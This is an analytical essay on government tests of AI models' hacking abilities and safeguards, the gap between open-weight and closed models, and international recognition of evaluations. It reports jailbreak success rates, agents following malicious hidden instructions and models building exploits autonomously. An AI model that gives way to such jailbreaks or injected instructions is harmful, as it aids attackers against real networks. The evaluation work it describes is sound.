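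The second was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

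That difference is much too large to be due to chance. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. It does show that Kimi K3 can break into a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in.

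Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their filters switched off, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what each company's customers can do.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers built in.

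### From points to success rates

CAISI combines many tests into one score with item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The odds that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. Since 400 points on CAISI's scale represent a tenfold increase in the odds, a lead of D points multiplies the odds of success by 10^(D/400).

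In May 2026, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^1.15, or about 14.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on a task | Its odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The same lead produces a gap of 51 percentage points on a hard task but only 9 on an easy one. An evaluator who uses mostly easy tests will therefore find the two models nearly equal.

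The method assumes that a task hard for one model is hard for all models. That is only roughly true, and a model strong in mathematics but weak in hacking doesn't fit well on a single scale. CAISI chose this simple version because it predicts results well, and CAISI also fits a separate scale for hacking.

### The reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI published its first comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The difference in safeguards was greater. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models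 to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with.

By May 2026 CAISI was measuring the gap in months. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

| Test | Who can see the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
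|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | Anyone | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science | Anyone | 90% | 96% |
| Hacking challenges | Anyone | 32% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | CAISI | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | A few outside parties | 46% | 79% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests. CAISI stresses that two of them are private, but the widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are public. How difficult the tests are and what kind of work they involve seem to matter at least as much as whether they are private.

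GLM-5.2 came closer to the American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months.

The British institute, AISI, separately tested GLM-5.2 on 70 of its own short hacking tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found the model comparable to Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one government's choice of tasks, although both institutes use the same British testing software. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on that result because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

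Findings about GLM-5.2's safeguards vary more. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused when asked to build attacks step by step as an agent. SaferAI, the French non-profit, reported that the model refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's result shows that the model has safeguards that respond mainly to how a request is worded, whereas SaferAI's result alone would suggest that it has none.

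### The same benchmark in Washington and Tokyo

In October 2026 Japan's institute ran ExploitBench on two GLM models, which is the closest another country has come to repeating an American government test. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the scores out of 16, and the table converts them to percentages.

| Model | CAISI | CAISI with UK AISI | Japan | Z.ai |
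|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24% | 17.5%, then 21.0% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | | 32.6% | |
| GLM-5.3 | About 61% | | 3.8%, then 52.1% | About 54% |

The Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3, a score of 3.8%, was badly wrong. It was far below the predecessor's score, although other testers had already reported that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking. The institute read the records and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never submitted its work to the scoring tool. It then changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 52.1%.

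With those settings, the Japanese and American scores for GLM-5.2 are almost identical. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is higher at least partly because CAISI gave the model three tries at each task and kept the best, while the Japanese institute gave it one. The gap for Opus 4.8 is harder to explain. CAISI tested that model with its filters off, which the Japanese institute may not have been able to do, and the institute repeated its tests with the new settings only for the GLM models.

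This episode shows why published scores are useful to other governments even when they run their own tests. If nobody else had tested GLM-5.3, the Japanese institute would have had less reason to suspect a mistake. In its earlier note, on 2 October, the institute had concluded that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 and reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks, while Opus reached it on one.

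A benchmark's weaknesses remain even when evaluators agree on its results. The Japanese institute points out that ExploitBench runs V8 alone, without the browser's other protections, and that a model's training data may have included descriptions of the known V8 flaws used in the benchmark.

However, other tests of GLM-5.3 gave similar results. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. Epoch AI tested whether the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

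Anthropic also tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous, but its view of the model's ability is consistent with the government results.

### How many months behind?

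Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two months to more than eight. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI's estimate was eight months.

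| Model | Estimate by | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 5 months; over 7 on the simulated network | Hacking only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | A general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months overall; 4 in hacking | Benchmarks in four fields |
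| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months; almost 7 on the simulated network | Hacking only |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | The same general index |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | Hacking only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December | Another Artificial Analysis index, for comparisons over time |

Newer models explain part of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Raschka's of three. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out in November, half a year after CAISI's report on DeepSeek, and CAISI's estimate had already fallen to six months with GLM-5.2. But the three estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro concern the same model, so the passage of time can't explain why they differ.

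Statistical error can't explain them either. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scores roughly 460 points higher than GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. That is a gain of nearly 60 points a month, so the margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, equals about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests probably matters most. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private ones but four to six on public ones. Public questions may end up in training data, and developers may work hardest on the skills that well-known benchmarks test. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar problems, like those that usually come up in an attack on a particular company's network.

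The result also depends on how each researcher counts time. Raschka counts the days since a closed model first matched or beat an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on his index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before his calculation. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days before. A gap of 14 points between the two open models therefore became a gap of 84 days, while the best closed model was 31 points above Kimi. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi was 64 days behind in early November and 93 in December.

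Open models can trail by more or less in hacking than they do overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a general gap of four months, shorter than its later figure for hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, with a shorter gap in hacking than overall. The timing of releases may explain this. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in hacking that the British institute had measured, which left open models with much more to catch up on. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test building exploits.

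An average can also hide how soon a particular dangerous skill spreads. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag can still be right for GLM-5.3's overall level, because a model may acquire a new skill without being as good at it as the first model that had it.

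Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons have been similar because the strongest Chinese models are generally open-weight. But among open-weight models, Raschka's figures put China about three months ahead of the United States.

None of the estimates includes models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap between the best American and Chinese systems could be larger or smaller than any of the estimates.

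### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and its private tests favour American models more than public tests do. CAISI replies that it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results. It also ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

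These are good precautions. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI gave the model Z.ai's own instructions, without which it would have scored 5 to 10% lower. Fixing the list of tests in advance prevents CAISI from dropping those that turn out badly for American models, but it doesn't show that the list was balanced. The British result for GLM-5.2 is more reassuring, at least for hacking.

CAISI's choice of American models also affects the comparison. The four in its 2025 report came from two companies. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, noted that the report left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful content. Concordia AI found that Grok was becoming riskier, so including it might have made the gap between American and Chinese safeguards look smaller.

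CAISI's safeguard tests also compare different kinds of product. It tested the American models with the companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters. CAISI explains that people who host the model themselves would use it this way. The comparison is right for judging what a criminal can do, but less useful to a bank that buys GLM-5.2 from a provider that adds its own filters.

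Equal token limits may put cheap models at a disadvantage. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek completes some steps only occasionally, but not if there is a step it can't complete at all. Comparing models on equal dollar budgets would probably show a smaller gap.

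### What Chinese evaluators found

The best American models also lead in hacking in Chinese tests, such as those in Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report. This supports CAISI's general conclusion, because a state-backed Chinese lab has no obvious reason to exaggerate an American lead.

Evaluators agree less about individual Chinese models. NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but in Shanghai AI Lab's evaluation, Kimi K2 scored far below the Qwen, GLM and MiniMax models. The two institutions may have tested different versions of Kimi K2, and the lab's score covers only hacking.

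Concordia AI's scores are harder to compare with CAISI's, because its risk index combines capabilities and safeguards, which CAISI measures separately. A model like Kimi K3, which is weaker than the best American models but has fewer protections, could rank below them on CAISI's capability scale and above them on Concordia AI's risk index. The two organisations agree more clearly on the direction of change. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported a severalfold rise in risk, soon after the British and American institutes had found large improvements in models' hacking abilities.

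Chinese developers and officials don't seem to have published a detailed reply to any of the American reports. The companies mostly make their case with their own benchmark results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those results don't contradict the joint report, since a model can be excellent at office work and programming but much weaker at building attacks.

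Z.ai published no hacking or safeguard results for GLM-5.2. But the ExploitBench score it published for GLM-5.3 was only slightly lower than CAISI's, so the company and the American government roughly agree on how capable the model is. Moonshot had limited Kimi's help with offensive hacking by late October, three months after the joint report criticised its safeguards. No public evidence shows that the report prompted the change.

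### How Washington and London present the results

The two governments issued the same text about Kimi K3, and neither country's ministers seem to have commented separately. The text opens with the gap between Kimi and the American models, in keeping with CAISI's other reports. The complete break-in appears only further down, with the remark that such successes "are no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

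The governments differ more in what they publish separately. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk, it warned in the report that its measurements had known limitations and did not establish that any model was superior in general.

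CAISI's assignment under President Trump's AI Action Plan includes evaluating Chinese frontier models and assessing the state of international competition in AI, according to NIST. That assignment helps explain why nearly all of its published reports are about Chinese models, even apart from the reported halt in publishing on American ones.

The British institute's article on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. It describes the benefits and risks of open models, and treats the gap between open and closed models as the time companies have to strengthen their defences before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards. In this view, a gap of four to seven months is a reason to hurry, while the Commerce Department would probably present it as an American lead.

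The British approach is probably more useful for a country that builds no frontier models. Such a country's hospitals and banks need to know what attackers can do with the strongest model they can download, and an American lead doesn't protect them from attacks that use it.

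## Does one country accept another's evaluations?

No government appears to have agreed to accept another government's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. Governments read each other's reports, and some of their institutes test models together, but mutual recognition would also let one authority use another's result in its own decisions without repeating the test.

| Step | What the second country gets | Current example |
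|---|---|---|
| Reading a report | Whatever the first country published | CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which anyone can read |
| Exchanging confidential results | Scores, methods or warnings that the public doesn't see | The British and American memorandum of 2024 allows for it |
| Testing together | A share in producing the result | The report on Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Accepting a foreign result | A result that replaces its own test | None known |

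Joint tests can involve a little informal acceptance, because institutes that split up the work rely on each other's runs. This happened in the International Network's hacking exercise, but no member had to act on the results. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a 2024 briefing by the think tank CSIS, the Network's founders promised "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes. This means methods that fit together, which institutes need before they can accept each other's results, but it doesn't oblige them to accept any.

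A foreign result can replace a domestic test only where a country requires one. Neither the United States nor Britain requires a government test before a frontier model goes on sale, so a foreign test has no formal requirement to satisfy in either country. The EU and China do have legal requirements.

### The British and American memorandum

The UK and US governments signed their memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges and share information. The summary doesn't mention accepting each other's results.

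The institutes can share information only as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allow. Contracts may be the most restrictive, because a developer's confidentiality agreement with one institute can stop that institute from sharing results with the other, even if their governments trust each other completely.

The memorandum's current status is unclear. Neither government seems to have ended it, but both institutes have since changed their names and priorities. They still work together, as the Kimi K3 report shows. Despite the memorandum, the White House reportedly asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI. The summary doesn't give either institute a right to test the other country's models.

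### Could a British or American test count in Brussels?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires independent outsiders to test most new models with systemic risk. It defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. This definition doesn't mention nationality or exclude governments, so a foreign institute could qualify in principle.

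UK AISI has the necessary expertise and takes no money from the developers for its tests. It needs their permission to test, but so does any evaluator that a developer invites. The Code also requires good information security, and the institute's July 2026 incident would probably raise questions about its security.

The conditions on the test itself are harder to meet. The Code calls for evaluators to have access to the model version with the fewest protections and, where appropriate, to the model's reasoning. It also suggests 20 business days for testing. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, well short of that, though a test that short can still find a serious danger. The test must also cover the risk in question, so a report on hacking would leave the risks from weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation unassessed.

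Evaluations must be reproducible too. One way to show this is to give the AI Office the test data, the code and details of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities. CAISI could choose to share these, but the NSA could hardly do so for a classified benchmark.

A thorough British test, or an American one from CAISI, could probably count for the risks it covered. No public case has settled this, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what independence should require.

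Even if the AI Office accepted such a test, that would not be mutual recognition. The developer would be using the test as evidence that it had followed the Code, and would still have to judge for itself whether the risk was acceptable. The Commission could disagree and test the model itself. Following the Code also isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act.

Two other passages in the Code do not amount to recognition, though they could be read that way. One allows developers to avoid duplicating assessments that are still appropriate, but it refers to earlier assessments of the same model under the Code, not to those of foreign governments. The other tells developers to consider information from the International Network when they list a model's risks, if the AI Office has endorsed the Network for this purpose. It does not let them use foreign findings in place of a test.

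### Why Article 39 doesn't help

The AI Act's provision on foreign testers covers other kinds of AI. *Article 39* allows organisations from outside the EU to act as "notified bodies", which check whether certain products meet EU rules before they go on sale. The organisation's country must have an agreement with the EU, and the organisation must meet the same requirements as EU bodies or equivalent ones. *Recital 127*, an explanatory passage in the Act, encourages the European Commission to seek such agreements, in line with world trade rules.

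Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems are high-risk because of how they are used, while systemic risk comes from a model's general capabilities. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and it doesn't provide for notified bodies or certificates. An agreement under Article 39 could therefore let a Japanese laboratory certify a high-risk product for the European market, but it wouldn't give the laboratory any official role in testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

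In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) list mutual recognition of evaluation results among the ways UK AISI and the AI Office could work together. They think such close collaboration works best on subjects that aren't very sensitive and already have solid evidence to build on. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons meet neither condition, so recognition would probably have to start with less sensitive, better-studied subjects.

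### China's call for recognition

In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who has an official role in China as chair of TC260's AI safety working group, called for exploring international recognition of test results, AI Safety in China reported. He doesn't seem to have named a partner country or a type of test, and no agreement has followed.

The working group would be a reasonable place to start getting countries to accept each other's tests. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. These companies would save money if one test counted in several markets. TC260 also set up a study group that compares Chinese and international cybersecurity standards and helps China propose new ones.

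The first results to be recognised would probably concern product features rather than weapons or deception. The working group's two planned mandatory standards cover chatbots that imitate people and the security of AI agents. The agent standard includes human intervention in risky operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. A foreign laboratory could check a product for these features much more easily than it could establish that a model would not help a terrorist.

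### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the contact then lapsed. Presidents Trump and Xi revived it in 2026.

| Date | Agreed | On testing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned "best practices" |
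| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Nothing in either side's announcement of them |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Nothing reported |

In September the White House said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and China's State Council used almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These steps may help them avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but governments use an incident channel to report something that has already gone wrong, not to share what they found when they tested a model.

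The November summit in Shenzhen added little detail. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how the military agreement would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

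In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two countries use their dialogue to regularly exchange testing protocols and ways of reducing risks. Neither country would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. This would make progress easier because there would be nothing to negotiate, but neither country would have to use what it learned, let alone accept the other's evaluations.

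Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested technical exchanges on evaluation, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested exchanging evaluation and red-teaming methods. But Cai said China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone had defined, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A recognition scheme based on CAISI's benchmarks would presumably be such a framework.

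Former American negotiators are more doubtful. Kimmel, a former diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate 12 topics for the dialogue. The former officials rated only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software, as more likely than not to produce meaningful progress. The sample was small and selective because it came from Kimmel's network, but the former officials had taken part in official negotiations with China.

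It is also unclear who in China would take part in an exchange, because CAISI's nominal counterpart, CnAISDA, doesn't test models. Chinese researchers have argued that meaningful safety assessment requires access to the systems being assessed, but Asia Society points out that officials in Washington can easily interpret this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) anticipated this outcome fairly well. It suggested that the United States and China could agree on processes such as incident response, while safety thresholds and testing standards suited countries with similar values. The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on so far.

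### Two recognition schemes that work

Governments already accept each other's tests in other technical fields, including some that affect security. For example, more than 30 countries take part in the Common Criteria arrangement, which dates from 1998 and covers the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards.

Under the arrangement, a manufacturer first sets out what its product is supposed to protect against. A licensed laboratory tests the product using a method shared by all members. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members recognise. Officials from other member countries periodically review each certification body.

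Since 2014 the arrangement has covered only fairly basic levels of testing and types of product for which the members have agreed common requirements. A country can also refuse to rely on a certificate when the product will protect classified information, even if the certificate comes from a close ally that uses the same method.

The other scheme covers chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and the rules of good laboratory practice. A test guideline describes, for example, how to measure whether a substance poisons fish. The rules of good laboratory practice cover staff, equipment and records. Government inspectors visit the laboratories, and teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors. Several countries outside the OECD have joined, including India and Brazil.

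The OECD estimates that the scheme saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year, and it spares many laboratory animals. Countries accept each other's data but make their own decisions about chemicals. For example, a French regulator must accept a properly run Japanese study, but can still ban a chemical that Japan allows.

This separation would suit frontier AI better than a certificate would. Countries disagree about how much risk to tolerate, and most government evaluators avoid saying whether a model is safe to release. Countries could still agree that a model solved 29 of 41 tasks under stated conditions.

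China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but had joined neither scheme by 2025. Using the same method therefore isn't enough for countries to recognize each other's evaluations.

### What frontier evaluations lack

| Requirement | Common Criteria | Chemical data | Frontier evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared method | Common security requirements and testing method | OECD test guidelines | Voluntary guidance; each evaluator chooses its tests and budgets |
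| Approved testers | Licensed laboratories | Laboratories that governments inspect | No accreditation scheme in operation |
| Checks by other countries | Reviews of certification bodies | Evaluations of inspectors | None |
| Results that others can examine | Public certification reports | Full studies for regulators | Anything from public scores to classified ones |

A shared method is the requirement closest to being met, since the International Network's members can get almost the same score when they use the same settings. OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that reliable, standardised evaluation could help different countries' rules work together. For now, though, many efforts compete, and *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the transatlantic affairs think tank CEPA, calls them a "cacophony".

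Accreditation would be harder to arrange but is probably feasible. The European think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators according to their competence and independence. An accreditation body would have to decide what a competent evaluator must be able to do. Inspectors of chemical laboratories can check whether a laboratory followed the guideline, but inspectors of frontier AI evaluators would also have to judge whether the evaluators had tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, and no agreed procedure for that exists. The accreditation body could perhaps give applicants a model with known hidden abilities and see how many the applicants found.

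Secret benchmarks don't necessarily prevent one country from accepting another's evaluations. Chemical companies keep many studies from their competitors, but the regulators who rely on those studies can read them. A foreign authority could similarly rely on UK AISI's private hacking tasks if it could inspect them in confidence, though each additional government with a copy would make a leak more likely. But the NSA's benchmark is classified, so even friendly regulators in Brussels would have no way to tell what a score meant.

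A more basic problem is that AI models change. A chemical stays the same, so a good study can remain useful for decades. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product, and the manufacturer must have significant changes assessed. AI developers often change a model's filters, instructions and tools, sometimes between the outside test and the release. A British finding about an early version's safeguards might be wrong for the product sold in Europe a month later.

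Better techniques can also make an old result misleading even when the model hasn't changed. If new software lets a model complete attacks it failed at in an earlier test, a regulator who accepted the earlier result would underestimate the danger. Recognised results would therefore need to expire, probably within months rather than years.

AISI Japan's *活動報告書 概要版* (2026), a summary from its working group on conformity assessment, warns that conventional methods may not work for systems that keep changing. An international standard in preparation, ISO/IEC 42007, will provide a general framework but not the specific tests. The group puts mutual recognition in the last of its four steps, after research, the design of a scheme, and work on methods and organisation.

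Open-weight models avoid part of this problem because each published file stays the same. Two countries can confirm that they tested the same model, and either can repeat the other's work. It would be easiest for countries to start recognizing each other's evaluations with these models, but recognition would also be least useful here, since every country can run its own tests without permission.

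Rivalry mainly affects the peer reviews. Participating countries must let foreign officials examine how their testers work, and Washington is very unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors into CAISI, or Beijing to invite Americans into a laboratory linked to its security ministries. The two governments also disagree about who should organise international cooperation. A World Internet Conference report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues calls for a global system centred on the United Nations. The United States has called the UN's scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach".

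Britain, the EU and Japan could probably build a small scheme among themselves. But most of the models they want to test are American, so they would still depend on access that American companies, or the White House, can withhold.

### One model in four capitals

Suppose an American company has a closed model that is very good at hacking and virology. It wants to release the model in London, Brussels, Washington and Beijing in the same month. The Beijing release is the least realistic, since the leading American developers don't offer their models in mainland China.

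The company runs its own tests once and can use them in the first three places. The table shows what else happens.

| Place | What the law requires | Who tests again | Use of foreign results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | No federal test; California requires a published summary of the company's assessments | CAISI and the classified reviewers, if the company agrees | Officials can read them but needn't rely on them |
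| London | No test | UK AISI, if the company agrees | UK AISI can compare them with its own |
| Brussels | An assessment of every systemic risk, normally with outside testing | Independent evaluators; the AI Office, if it decides to investigate | A British or CAISI test may count as outside testing |
| Beijing | A safety assessment and registration | The company or a firm it hires; the local regulator can add questions | None apparent |

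Hacking gets the most attention. The company, CAISI, the classified reviewers and UK AISI could all test for it within a few weeks, and the AI Office could do so later. These tests overlap because each government wants its own answer and the company has agreed to help.

The EU might accept UK AISI's work on hacking and biology if the institute had enough time and access. The company would still need outside evaluators for loss of control and harmful manipulation, unless UK AISI had tested those thoroughly too. If the company changed its filters after the British test, someone would have to test the new ones. The test of the model's underlying abilities could still be valid if the model itself hadn't changed.

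The Chinese assessment would be almost entirely new work. The company would have to show that the model's answers on subjects such as politics and discrimination were acceptable in China. American and European results on viruses and hacking wouldn't help with this, and a European regulator would learn very little about weapons from the Chinese results.

Mutual recognition would remove fewer legal duties than one might expect. It would mainly save specialists' time in the weeks before a release, when several institutes want to test the same model. Countries would save little money by sharing automated hacking tests, but would gain more by sharing uplift studies, which need human participants.

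### Why testing twice can be useful

Repeating a test catches mistakes. If other countries had been required to accept the Japanese institute's first, faulty score for GLM-5.3, they would have treated a dangerous model as fairly harmless.

How much a second test helps depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If there is instead a 10% chance that a flaw in a shared test makes both miss it, and each evaluator's total chance of missing it is still 20%, both will miss it about 11% of the time. A second country therefore gains much more from writing its own test than from rerunning the first country's. This is an argument against sharing everything, including suppliers such as SecureBio, which writes biology tests for both CAISI and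 the European Commission.

There is less reason to repeat simple tests on which institutes already agree. Few people can evaluate frontier models well, and repeating routine benchmarks leaves them less time for risks that nobody has tested. According to an AISI update on the Network, France's INESIA has advised evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go deeper only if these reveal something. A government could likewise check a foreign result by repeating a small sample and running the full test only if the scores disagree. Similarly, Thurnherr and colleagues include mutual recognition in their list, but also suggest that the British and European bodies interpret results separately when the methods are uncertain.

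A country could also act immediately on a credible foreign warning but insist on its own test before relying on a foreign all-clear, because tests show that a model has a dangerous capability more reliably than they show that it lacks one. It wouldn't need a treaty to do this, only enough detail in the other country's report to see what the model had done.
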